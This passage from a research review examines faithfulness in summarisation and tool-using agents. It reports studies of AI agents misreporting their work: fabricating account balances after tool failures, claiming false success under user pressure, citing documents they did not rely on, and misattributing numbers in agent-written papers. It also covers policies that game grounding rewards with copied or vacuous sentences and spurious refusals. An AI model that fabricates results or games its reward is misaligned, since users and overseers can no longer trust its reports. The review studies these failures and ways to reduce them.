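| GPT-J, 2026 | 89.6 | 81.5 | – | 93.8 |
| BART, 2026 | 84.9 | 73.1 | – | 94.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 2026 | 91.4 | 90.2 | – | 93.5 |

RLHF lowered the score in all four rows, but this is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Both GPT-J rows use the same released RLHF model, so they reflect a single training run. On a second checker, FactCC, RLHF lowered GPT-J's score from 64.2 to 54.4 in the 2024 study but raised it from 30.9 to 34.1 in the 2026 study. The LLaMA starting model had already been through RLHF before its release, so its row shows only the effect of more preference training. BART's score fell the most, but BART has only 406 million parameters.

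The DPO column is more informative about the cause. When Choi and colleagues trained GPT-J on human preferences with DPO, the algorithm their own method also uses, its score fell by only 1.1 points. Further supervised training on human-written summaries, without any preferences, lowered it by 1.9. Human summaries are an imperfect standard too. Stiennon and colleagues examined 20 published news summaries that labelers had rated far below the first three sentences of the article, and ten of them contained information not in the article.

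Much of the larger loss under RLHF may therefore come from the reward model's errors and from how hard PPO optimised against them. The human preferences alone seem to have caused little loss, at least when applied through DPO.

The pairwise method is not the problem either. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) inserted false names and unsupported sentences into good summaries and used DPO to train models to prefer the originals. Like Ye and colleagues, they kept the two summaries in each pair close in style. A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 0.77 for faithfulness after DPO, compared with 0.73 after supervised training. At 3 and 7 billion parameters, the two methods tied.

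### Consistent summaries that lose the comparison

AI judges did not choose the more consistent summaries more often than the alternatives. Ye and colleagues had a small ChatGPT model compare summaries on factuality, informativeness, coherence and legibility. On Reddit posts, it chose their summaries over those of the RLHF models 39% to 43% of the time, and over those of the starting models 41% to 47%. GPT-3.5 chose Choi and colleagues' summaries over those from models trained with DPO on human preferences 47% or 50% of the time, depending on how the models generated text.

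The judges may have undervalued consistency, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study did, but ChatGPT's stated reasons suggest another explanation. The winning summaries contained more detail, while the more consistent ones left out details that might have been wrong. Ye and colleagues call the extra detail excessive, but some of it may have mattered. AlignScore would not have penalized its omission because it checks only what a summary contains.

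Shorter text also gives a checker fewer claims to reject. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models to decide whether online content broke a platform's rules, rewarding them for the correct label. The models' explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Measured factual errors also fell, but Liu and colleagues attribute this largely to the shorter text and conclude that grounding did not improve. A consistency score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of coverage, which neither comparison of summary training includes.

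People seem to notice large differences in how well the source document supports a summary. Choi and colleagues showed evaluators 100 pairs of summaries in which AlignScore rated one above 0.5 on its 0-to-1 scale and the other at or below it. The higher-scoring summary came from their own method in half of the pairs and from DPO on human preferences in the other half. Evaluators chose the higher-scoring summary in 69 pairs. They also report that their method won 51% of the comparisons overall, but that figure means little because they had balanced the pairs.

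### How a composite score hides a loss

Answering questions from documents adds another complication, because a model may answer from memory and cite the documents without relying on them. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) describes a case in which an agent finds a guideline and recommends the right heart drug, but justifies the choice with a 38% reduction in events, a number from its memory. The trial found 14%. A doctor who trusted the agent's number might monitor the patient less closely.

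Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to search medical guidelines, a database of medical facts and research abstracts, write a summary of the evidence with citations, and then answer a question. One version was rewarded only for correct answers. During training, its accuracy rose from 69.6% to 74.6%, but the share of its claims that had no citation, or had one that did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%.

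GPT-5.5 also scored the agent's output on five dimensions, and the composite score is their average.

| Dimension, from 0 to 5 | Before reinforcement learning | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | +0.60 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | +0.30 |
| Internal consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | +0.78 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | −0.43 |
| Avoidance of overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | −0.10 |
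| Composite | 3.42 | 3.65 | +0.23 |

The three gains add up to 1.68 points and the two losses to 0.53, so the average rises. Factual support could have fallen as far as 1.67 before the composite stopped improving. A developer who saw only the composite would have thought the agent had become more reliable.

An overall preference between two summaries also combines several qualities, with weights that nobody has written down. A policy can win more comparisons because its summaries cover more or read better, even if the source supports less of what they contain. Separate ratings of each quality, like those of Stiennon and colleagues, would reveal this loss of faithfulness if the raters caught the errors.

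Chen and colleagues then replaced the retrieved documents with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 5 points for the agent rewarded only for correct answers, and by 17 points for a version whose reward also required the cited documents to support the answer. The first agent was apparently answering mostly from memory and adding citations that looked right.

This reward was for correctness and wasn't based on human preferences or polished prose. It failed to protect faithfulness because it didn't depend on whether the citations were accurate, and the policy could earn it without relying on the documents. The same could happen with a preference reward, so a loss of faithfulness after training isn't enough to show that raters or reward models favoured polish.

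### Search agents that don't use what they find

Other agents trained on correct answers also make poor use of their sources. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested several agents that alternate between reasoning and searching. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the reasoning after each search was grounded in the text the search returned. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the better agents met this standard only 56% to 59% of the time. Another agent, DeSA-7B, met it 16% of the time, although its answers were about as accurate.

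One version of the agent Search-R1 was rewarded for correct answers, and another was also rewarded for following the required format. Both answered about 43% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, but the rate of grounded reasoning was 24% with the format reward, compared with 56% without it. The version with the format reward often moved straight to another search without discussing what it had just found.

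A format reward depends only on the response, so this is a small example of weaker use of the source accompanying a reward that ignores the prompt. The agent became worse at explaining itself, so this isn't an example of more polished text. The study compares finished agents and doesn't score the models before reinforcement learning, so it can't show that rewarding correct answers made their reasoning less faithful.

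### Summaries that lose their emotion

A summary can keep the facts of a post but lose how the writer felt. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral*, trained two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and used a classifier to score the sentiment of the summaries. The variance of these scores fell from 0.210 after supervised training to between 0.141 and 0.168 after DPO, and to 0.121 after PPO with a medium KL penalty. The distance between the sentiment of the sources and that of the summaries also rose, from 0.082 to 0.145 after PPO. In a small check with 50 pairs, three annotators also found the RLHF summaries more neutral.

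Whether a change in tone counts as unfaithful depends on the task. A neutral summary of an angry complaint may suit a busy reader, but it would mislead a company that wants to know how upset its customers are. Labelers in the 2020 experiment were told to consider whether a summary matched the post's style, but style came last in a list that gave more weight to earlier items.

Krasitskii and colleagues attribute the flattening to the KL penalty, which is hard to accept. The penalty pulls the policy towards the more expressive supervised model, so a stronger penalty should bring the variance back up towards 0.210. In their results, the variance instead falls from 0.184 with the weakest penalty to 0.073 with the strongest. They also state that the penalty accounts for 82% of the suppression of emotional words, but in their table 82% is the share of the penalty's own effect on those words that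 is negative, not its share of all suppression. Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) put its share of all suppression at 62% in a companion paper, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization*. The flattening may well be real, since it appears with both PPO and DPO, but these papers don't explain it convincingly.

### Does preference training cause the loss?

A study can attribute a loss of faithfulness to preference training only if it compares the same model before and after that training. Such comparisons disagree. Human accuracy ratings improved in the 2020 experiment, while AlignScore fell for GPT-J and BART. The models, reward models and measures all differed, so the later results don't overturn the earlier one. The sentiment results also compare models before and after training, but they measure tone.

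To show that the preferences themselves are to blame, a study must also train the same model with the same algorithm on different labels. Choi and colleagues came closest when they trained GPT-J with DPO on human preferences and, separately, on their automatic pairs. The comparison isn't clean, because the human data contained many more pairs and its summaries came from different sources. Still, it suggests that the human preferences did little to improve or reduce faithfulness.

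The lost comparisons in both studies show only that a judge's overall preference can differ from a checker's score. The medical agent and the search agents show that faithfulness can be poor, or get worse, without preference training.

All the policies in these experiments are small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The medical study also tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for comparison and found that 8.8% of its claims lacked support from a citation. The experiments used newer models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, only to judge faithfulness and did not test those models' own summaries and answers. The size of any loss in current frontier models is therefore unknown.

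## Reporting what a tool returned

When a user asks an agent whether last night's backup worked, the model writes a *call*, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The *harness*, the software that connects the model to its tools, reads the call and runs the tool. Code called a *formatter* turns the tool's internal result into text (the *payload*), the harness adds the payload to the model's input, and the model writes its answer. The answer can be wrong because the tool never ran, the payload held nothing usable, the model attached a returned value to the wrong thing, or the formatter misdescribed what the tool did.

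Tool results leave a model unusually little room to fill gaps from memory. A medical agent can answer some questions without its documents, but a model can't know from training how many files failed to copy last night. If the tool result doesn't include that number, the only faithful answer is that the number is unavailable.

### When the payload holds no usable value

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what a model does in that situation, using 1,024 questions about 16 fictional internal systems, including a bank, a warehouse and a medical records system. Each question asked for an exact value that only the tool could supply, such as the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. The model had to call the tool, and every call returned the same useless payload, so retrying couldn't help.

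The payloads failed in eight ways. Two of them, a server error and a timeout, came with "status: error". The other six came with "status: ok" but no usable value. A larger model then sorted the responses into four groups, which are easiest to see with a payload that gives the balance as "#Zx!!":

- An *honest report* withholds the balance and explains that the service returned an unreadable value.
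- An *unfaithful refusal* also withholds it but gives a false reason, such as not being able to access account balances.
- A *hedged* response passes on the value with a warning that it may be corrupted.
- A *fabrication* states a balance without any warning.

Sethi and colleagues count fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest. Their main analysis covers 688 of the questions. The other 336 fell outside the tool's declared purpose, so a refusal that cited the tool's limits would have been true.

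A short deployment prompt instructed the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. With this prompt, 97 of the 688 responses (14.10%) were dishonest, and all but one were fabrications. With a neutral prompt that lacked this instruction, 10.17% of responses were dishonest. The table breaks both figures down by type of failure.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest, neutral prompt | Dishonest, deployment prompt |
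|---|---|---:|---:|
| A "redacted" placeholder | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable information | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| A response without the requested field | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Text cut off before the value | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The status line evidently matters a great deal. The 45.3% figure is harder to interpret because the fabrication label covers both invented balances and responses that repeat the useless payload as the answer, such as "The current balance is #Zx!!". The distinction matters because a user can see that something went wrong if the balance is given as "[REDACTED]", but not if it is given as "$4,182.30".

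The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, dates from 2025 and is far behind current models. The three other models in the study are also old, and all three fabricated more under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one. Even for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the 14.10% figure is imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 21%, because the rate varied so much between systems.

### One instruction in the prompt

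Sethi and colleagues then added an instruction to the deployment prompt that required the model to write a line before answering, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The model had to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value, and the instruction listed examples, including errors, empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text. Dishonest responses fell from 97 to 6 (0.87%).

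Telling the model to check the payload without giving it a failure status to declare worked less well. When this instruction was added to the prompt, 6.54% of responses were still dishonest, and when it replaced the instruction to rely on the tool, 4.51% were. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a named alternative to answering. They audited the prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks and found none that offered such an alternative or included instructions for when a tool fails.

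Their explanation is plausible, but the successful instruction also lists most of the kinds of failure in the benchmark, and that list may have helped as much as the status line. The researchers selected the instruction on eight of the 16 systems and confirmed it on the other eight, but both halves contained the same kinds of failure. The instruction also worked less well in the frameworks' own prompts. Dishonesty fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on the confirmation systems with CrewAI's prompt, and from 12.06% to 5.81% on the full set with smolagents' prompt.

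Every payload in the benchmark was useless, so a model that always declared failure would have scored perfectly. Testing whether the instruction makes a model reject good data would require matching questions for which the tool works. The backup test relied on the same contrast.

### When the failure is visible

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models do not always report a failure honestly even when they can see it, despite the near-zero rates for signalled errors. In each of its 100 tasks, the model received a request and a record of a tool call that had visibly failed. Human annotators checked each of the 3,600 responses for *false success*, an unsupported claim that the action or task had succeeded.

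The researchers compared an ordinary prompt with two alternatives. One told the model to claim only what it had observed and to disclose the limitation. The other required a report with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to be transparent | Four-field report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
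| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

These averages combine very different rates. For GPT-5.6 Terra, Nemotron Super 3 and Claude Sonnet 5 under the ordinary prompt, false success was near zero when the request was neutral or urgent, or when the user made clear what answer they expected. It reached 85.0% in tasks that forced a choice, and was also common when the user wanted the failure concealed. The results for plain requests agree with those of Sethi and colleagues, but under some kinds of pressure from the user the same models often claimed a success they had not observed. Each kind of pressure was tested on different tasks, so we can't tell how much the pressure itself contributed.

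The four-field report also increased the share of useful responses from 74.9% to 98.8%. As with the status line, the evidence has a gap, because none of the 100 tasks had a working tool.

Laboratories' figures for ordinary use are much lower, but they don't separate false reports about tools from other unwanted behaviour. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, a news article about that model's system card, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a user would strongly object to, such as making up research results, in about 0.25% of OpenAI employees' coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

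### When the data are incomplete

A truncated result can be more misleading than an error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and made the tools fail in nine ways. In one task, the agent read a file that the fault had cut in half, added up the rows it received and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", although the correct total was $48,750.

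Of 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 17.3% ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Partial data led to the most fabrication, at 38.3% of runs. That figure may understate the problem, because the fault left the tool's output unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

The researchers checked that the payload's content was responsible by breaking the same call at the same point and varying only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result and 16.0% when the tool denied access. The 16.0% rate is another exception to the near-zero rates for signalled errors. These tasks had several steps and other possible routes to an answer, which gave agents more material for a wrong answer.

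Telling agents never to invent a value cut fabrication from 15% to 6% of runs in which the system denied permission to read a file. It didn't help with partial data (38% before, 40% after), presumably because the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing. Written reasoning seems to help them notice. When the researchers removed it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% with partial data, although the share of correct answers stayed the same.

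Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that compares the values in an answer with the tool outputs. It reduced fabrication to 10.8% overall but only to 32.1% with partial data, where checking the numbers can miss an unsupported claim about what they cover. In the revenue example, the agent correctly summed the rows it had but described the total as "across all rows".

### When the tool never ran

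Some agents report a tool's result without having run the tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often 13 older models did this on simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tasks. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes 3, an 8-billion-parameter open model. The rule used to detect these cases misses about a third of those that AI judges flag.

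Much of this came from the harness. A model was supposed to wait for a tool's result before answering, but the harness did not stop it after it wrote the call. If the same output also contained a final answer, the harness accepted the answer and never ran the call. The proprietary models finished 469 runs without running a tool call, and in 462 of them they had written a call and a final answer together. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with an interface built for tool calls.

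The models still differed widely within the same harness, and some almost never made the error it allowed, so the interface can't be the whole cause. Gurram suggests stopping the model's output after a call or rejecting an answer that follows an unexecuted call. Either should remove much of the problem without any training.

The study also shows how a scoring rule can reward such answers. The benchmark's reference texts described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") instead of giving the right value, and a simple text-matching score accepted 63.4% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers. The model had run no tool in 94% of those tasks. Gurram checked the calls and reported values against the simulator and found that only 5.6% of the answers were correct.

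### Real numbers in the wrong place

An agent that has run many experiments may report a number that a tool returned for the wrong experiment. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, looked for this error in research papers written by nine agents, including several built on recent frontier models. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers. Of the 211 that were reported results, 158 matched the right result in the agent's files and 53 did not.

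For 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, the value existed in the files but belonged to something else. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, the researchers estimated this share at 81%. In one paper, an "error" of 0.045 was the standard deviation of a different run. In others, a single run's result appeared as the average of three, and a baseline figure appeared as the result of the proposed method.

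Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that misattribution is more common than invention, but their own control makes the size of the difference doubtful. When they changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would therefore often match something by coincidence too. For example, one paper's "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds. Many of the other cases look like real mix-ups, but the 81% is better read as an upper estimate.

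The same control shows that checking whether a reported value appears somewhere in the tool outputs is nearly useless, because this check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that also compares the words around the number with the label on the stored result. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were traceable to the right result. But it certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a reward that treated uncertified results as false would penalise a great deal of accurate reporting. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human annotators, accepted nearly all the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place.

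### Faithful answers to a misleading payload

A careful enough reader could in principle find all these mistakes by comparing the report with the tool's output or the record of calls, except where a truncated result looks complete. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a historical archive's research assistant whose tools worked but whose formatters misdescribed the results. One tool searched only the first million characters of each text. When it did not find a word in a transcript of 1,261,167 characters, its output still began with a statement that the word did not occur and that the tool had "Searched the FULL text". An agent that repeats this output is faithful to its source but may be wrong about the document.

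Jeffries gave Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same results with the misleading wording and with corrected wording. The table shows how often their answers contained a claim that the archive's data contradicted or could not support.

| What the output left out | Misleading wording | Corrected wording |
|---|---:|---:|
| Part of the text was not searched | 100% | 8% |
| More documents matched than the list showed | 62% | 0% |
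| A page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The corrected wording sometimes also included instructions on what not to claim, so the added facts may not account for all of the improvement. The agents also had to answer from a single tool output, while a deployed agent could have looked for more information. The agents made a different kind of error with identifiers. The user wanted the number of a page scan, but the output contained only a document number, and the agents usually presented it as the scan number even when a label showed the difference.

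AI verifiers were misled in the same way. Jeffries wrote false answers for the first three kinds of omission and showed them to verifiers with each version of the output. The verifiers accepted all 90 with the misleading wording and rejected all 90 with the corrected wording. In another test, with 46 false answers that agents had written, verifiers that saw only the tool output accepted 96% when asked whether the answer was supported and 98% when asked whether it was correct. They rejected all 46 only when they had the missing facts and were asked whether the answer was correct.

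A source-aware reward has the same limitation as these verifiers. If it compares the answer with the payload, it will give a high score to an answer that faithfully reports "Searched the FULL text", so the developer has to correct the formatter.

### Is the reward to blame?

There is good theoretical reason to suspect the reward. Sethi and colleagues point out that tool-use benchmarks scoring only the final answer give an invented value and an honest failure report the same score when neither contains the right answer. A model trained with this scoring rule would be rewarded for guesses that happen to be right, but not for honestly reporting that a tool failed.

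Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an honest failure report earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$ points. If a guess is right with probability $p$, guessing pays on average when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

Suppose an agent gets one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or saying that it doesn't know. Guessing then scores higher on average than admitting ignorance whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, if a backup tool's status report breaks at random and 95% of backups have no failed files, an agent that reports "0 files failed" whenever the status report is broken averages 0.95 points in those cases. Saying that the report is broken would score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded 19 points.

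An account balance is different because a guess is practically never right. The invented balance and the honest report both earn zero, so GRPO, which compares outputs for the same prompt, provides no training signal to prefer one over the other. The model's behaviour then depends on what it learned from other tasks, where stating a value usually earned the reward. A preference reward could make invention more likely if the raters don't see the payload, since a specific balance looks more helpful than an apology.

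The effect of a few lines in the prompt shows that the reward can't be the only influence. The status line cut dishonesty by more than 90% without changing the model's weights, so the model already had most of the ability it needed to recognise a failed call and report it. The reward may still have taught it to state a value by default. Pretraining could have taught this too, because text on the internet rarely answers a question by saying that the answer is unavailable. Other errors came from the harness that discarded calls and the formatters that hid search limits, and no change in the reward would have fixed those components.

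A training experiment could separate these causes. Several copies of one model would train on the same tasks, with the same algorithm, prompt and interface, and differ only in how training treats failed calls. Some would be scored on correct answers, with or without credit for honestly reporting a failure. Others would learn from the preferences of raters who either could or couldn't see the payload. If fabrication rose above its starting level only when raters couldn't see the payload, the likely cause would be preferences for polished text. If it rose whenever honest reports earned no credit, the likely cause would be the scoring rule. The experiment would also need kinds of failure absent from training, and working tools to catch a policy that always reports failure.

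Related experiments cover parts of this. Rewarding supporting citations made Chen and colleagues' medical agent rely more on its documents, but those documents were usable. Gurram cites two studies of tool hallucination. Relign trains models to defer, and *The Reasoning Trap* found that models trained to reason better hallucinated tools more often. The latter finding is compatible with Kaynar and colleagues' finding that written reasoning helps, because they varied whether an already trained model wrote out its reasoning, not its training.

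OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the most direct attempt to reward honest failure reports. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that it could not complete, including some with disabled tools or tools that returned error codes, and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them. With broken browsing tools, 11% of its responses were deceptive, compared with 61% for its predecessor, o3. When images were removed from questions about charts, the figures were 9% and 87%. OpenAI also suggests that reinforcement learning can teach deception, because a model can earn a high reward by tricking a fallible grader. The improvement over o3 is large, but this reward may not explain all of it, because the two models differ in many other ways. A disabled tool is also easier to recognise than a truncated file that looks complete.

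## Rewards that check each claim against the source

A developer can reward faithfulness directly by comparing each output with its source during training. In the usual design, a program splits the output into sentences, or a language model breaks it into claims that each state one fact. A checker then decides whether the source supports each sentence or claim. The reward is the share that the source supports.

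If the tool result contains "37 files failed", it supports only one of the three claims in the polished backup report, that the backup completed successfully. The polished report earns 1/3, and the plain one ("412 GB saved. 37 files failed.") earns 1. If the tool result contains "0 files failed" instead, the polished report earns 2/3 and the plain one earns 1/2. Changing the number of failed files reverses which report scores higher, so this reward passes the test of changing one detail, as long as the checker judges the claims correctly.

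However, a policy can also raise its score from 1/3 to 1 by deleting the two unsupported claims. "The backup completed successfully" then gets the same score as the report that mentions the 37 files.

### Early versions

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) used an entailment model as the reward for one-sentence summaries of news articles. An entailment model estimates how likely one text is to follow from another. The entailment model gave a single score to the whole summary, and a KL penalty kept the policy close to a supervised model.

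With a weak penalty, training raised the share of summaries the checker accepted from 63.9% to 94.7%. Human raters, who had to reject a summary for any slight deviation from the article, accepted 27.3% before training and 56.6% after. Both figures rose by about 30 points, so the gain was real. But the raters still rejected more than 40% of the trained policy's summaries, even though the checker accepted almost all of them.

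Some of the gain came from leaving out details. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the checker's verdict changed during training, usually from rejection to acceptance. In 27 of them, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. The omissions probably did little harm, because raters found that the trained policy's summaries captured the important information more often than the supervised model's (78.0% against 61.6%). The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, left out much more and wrote summaries half as long as the human-written ones.

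Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, gave rewards for individual sentences. Annotators marked errors in answers that were based on supplied passages, and the researchers used these marks to train three reward models. These scored the relevance of each part of a sentence, the passages' support for each sentence, and the completeness of the whole answer. The resulting policy made fewer factual errors than a policy trained on overall preferences. The latter still made far fewer factual errors than the supervised model, so overall preferences did reward some faithfulness here.

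Wu and colleagues removed one reward at a time and found that they needed all three. Without the relevance reward, answers were about 75% longer and copied a lot of text from the passages. Without the completeness reward, answers were concise and accurate but left out relevant information. Without the factuality reward, the policy answered from memory and often hallucinated.

### Why copying raises the score

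Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, examined what the supported share rewards when a developer uses no other reward. They count a word as copied if it belongs to a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages. They count a sentence as copied if at least half its words are copied, and as *authored* otherwise.

Copied sentences are safer. In a dataset of 131,087 sentences from answers based on documents, human annotators had marked errors in 12.2% of the authored sentences and 1.9% of the copied ones. Pham and colleagues work out what this does to the reward. Write $A$ for the share of an answer's authored sentences that the source supports, $C$ for the same share among its copied sentences, and $k$ for the fraction of all its sentences that are copied. Copied sentences contribute $kC$ to the reward and authored ones contribute $(1-k)A$, so

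$$R = kC + (1-k)A = A + k\,(C - A).$$

With the human error rates, $A$ is 0.878 and $C$ is 0.981. An answer that copies 40% of its sentences gets a reward of 0.878 + 0.4 × 0.103, or about 0.92. Copying 70% raises the reward to about 0.95, even though the sentences the model writes itself are no better grounded. The gain is small, but GRPO can amplify small differences in reward.

Copying can be faithful and useful, as when a backup report repeats "37 files failed" word for word. But a policy can get a higher reward by copying whatever is easy to copy, whether or not it answers the question.

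### What the policy learned

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on the supported share and tested it on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that each need several short answers. Exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the response. A sentence is *vacuous* if the checker accepts it when given only the question instead of the passages. For example, "The song was released" is vacuous in reply to a question about a song. The copying column counts words, whereas $k$ counts sentences.

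| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |
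| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum while the answers got much worse. By the end of training, 81% of the answers contained no authored sentence. Llama-3.1-8B, trained the same way, learned an even simpler way to get a high reward. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released.", and it reached a reward of 99.8 with an exact match of 0.5.

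With the KL penalty, copying stayed near its original level, but the policy refused more than twice as often and wrote more vacuous sentences. Pham and colleagues argue that a stronger penalty would not help, because the best policy under a KL penalty still favours whatever raises the reward, so strengthening the penalty would shrink the real improvement along with the shortcut. The theoretical argument is sound, but they tested only one penalty strength, and a stronger one might still have given a better compromise.

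The copy penalty subtracted just enough reward to cancel the average advantage of a copied sentence. The policy stopped copying and refused 64.5% of the questions instead. The average reward still reached 92.0. It could not have exceeded 35.5 if refusals had earned nothing, so the checker must have scored most of them as supported statements. Across the four models and five sets of questions tested, 47.2% of refusals under the copy penalty were wrong, because the passages answered those questions at least in part.

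Changing the algorithm didn't remove the incentive either. DPO increased copying even when the two answers in each training pair had copied almost equally.

Policies also learn to write sentences that add no information when the checker scores their reasoning. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes a reward that gave each sentence of a model's reasoning +1 if the supplied text supported it and −1 if it did not. The model learned to write correct but uninformative steps, so the researchers penalized them separately.

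### Rewarding only authored sentences

Pham and colleagues propose a remedy called *Authored-Sentence Credit* (ASC). A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests. It must not be copied, the question alone must not be enough for the checker to accept it, and the passages must support it. If the checker gives a probability $p$ that the passages support a sentence that has passed the first two tests, the credit is

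$$\phi(p) = \max\left\{0,\ 1 - \frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}\right\}.$$

The credit is 0 when $p$ is 0.5 or less, about 0.26 when it is 0.6, 0.85 when it is 0.9 and 1 when it is 1. The policy therefore gets more credit for sentences to which the checker assigns a high $p$ than for those just above 0.5.

ASC also changes which outputs GRPO compares. Ordinary GRPO gives every word of an answer the same advantage, so it reinforces the bad sentences in a good answer along with the good ones. Suppose one answer has two grounded sentences and one copied sentence, and another has two grounded sentences and one unsupported sentence. Their shares of supported sentences are 1 and 2/3. If these are the only two answers in the group, GRPO gives every sentence in the first an advantage of +1 and every sentence in the second −1, which reinforces the copied sentence in the first and discourages the two grounded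 sentences in the second.

ASC puts all six sentences into one group. If the four grounded sentences get full credit and the other two get none, the mean is 2/3 and the standard deviation is 0.47. Each grounded sentence then gets an advantage of about +0.7, whichever answer it is in, and the copied and unsupported sentences each get about −1.4.

The researchers trained four models with up to 9 billion parameters and tested each on five sets of questions, for 20 cases in total. In the median case, ASC lowered the error rate of authored sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported authored sentences by 46%. Refusals, copying and vacuous sentences fell in all 20 cases. Two AI judges rated the answers about as good overall as the original models' answers, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%.

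Human annotators checked one authored sentence from each model for 250 questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B. They found 24.8% of ASC's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% of the original model's. This confirms the improvement, but the reduction of about a quarter is smaller than the 38% the AI judge measured for the same model and question set.

ASC's advantage over a simpler baseline is also less clear than the headline results suggest. The baseline kept the comparison between sentences but rewarded any supported sentence, including copied and vacuous ones. Its authored sentences had a lower average error rate than ASC's for three of the four models. Pham and colleagues mostly exclude it from their ranking because it typically copied 3.8 percentage points more than the original models, above their limit of 3. The judges preferred ASC's answers to the baseline's only 51% of the time.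 ASC wrote more supported sentences of its own, but the difference may be small for a user who doesn't mind quotations.

The extra sentences also added few key points. On the questions with reference answers, ASC's answers covered 46.8% of the key points in those references, compared with 45.0% for the original models.

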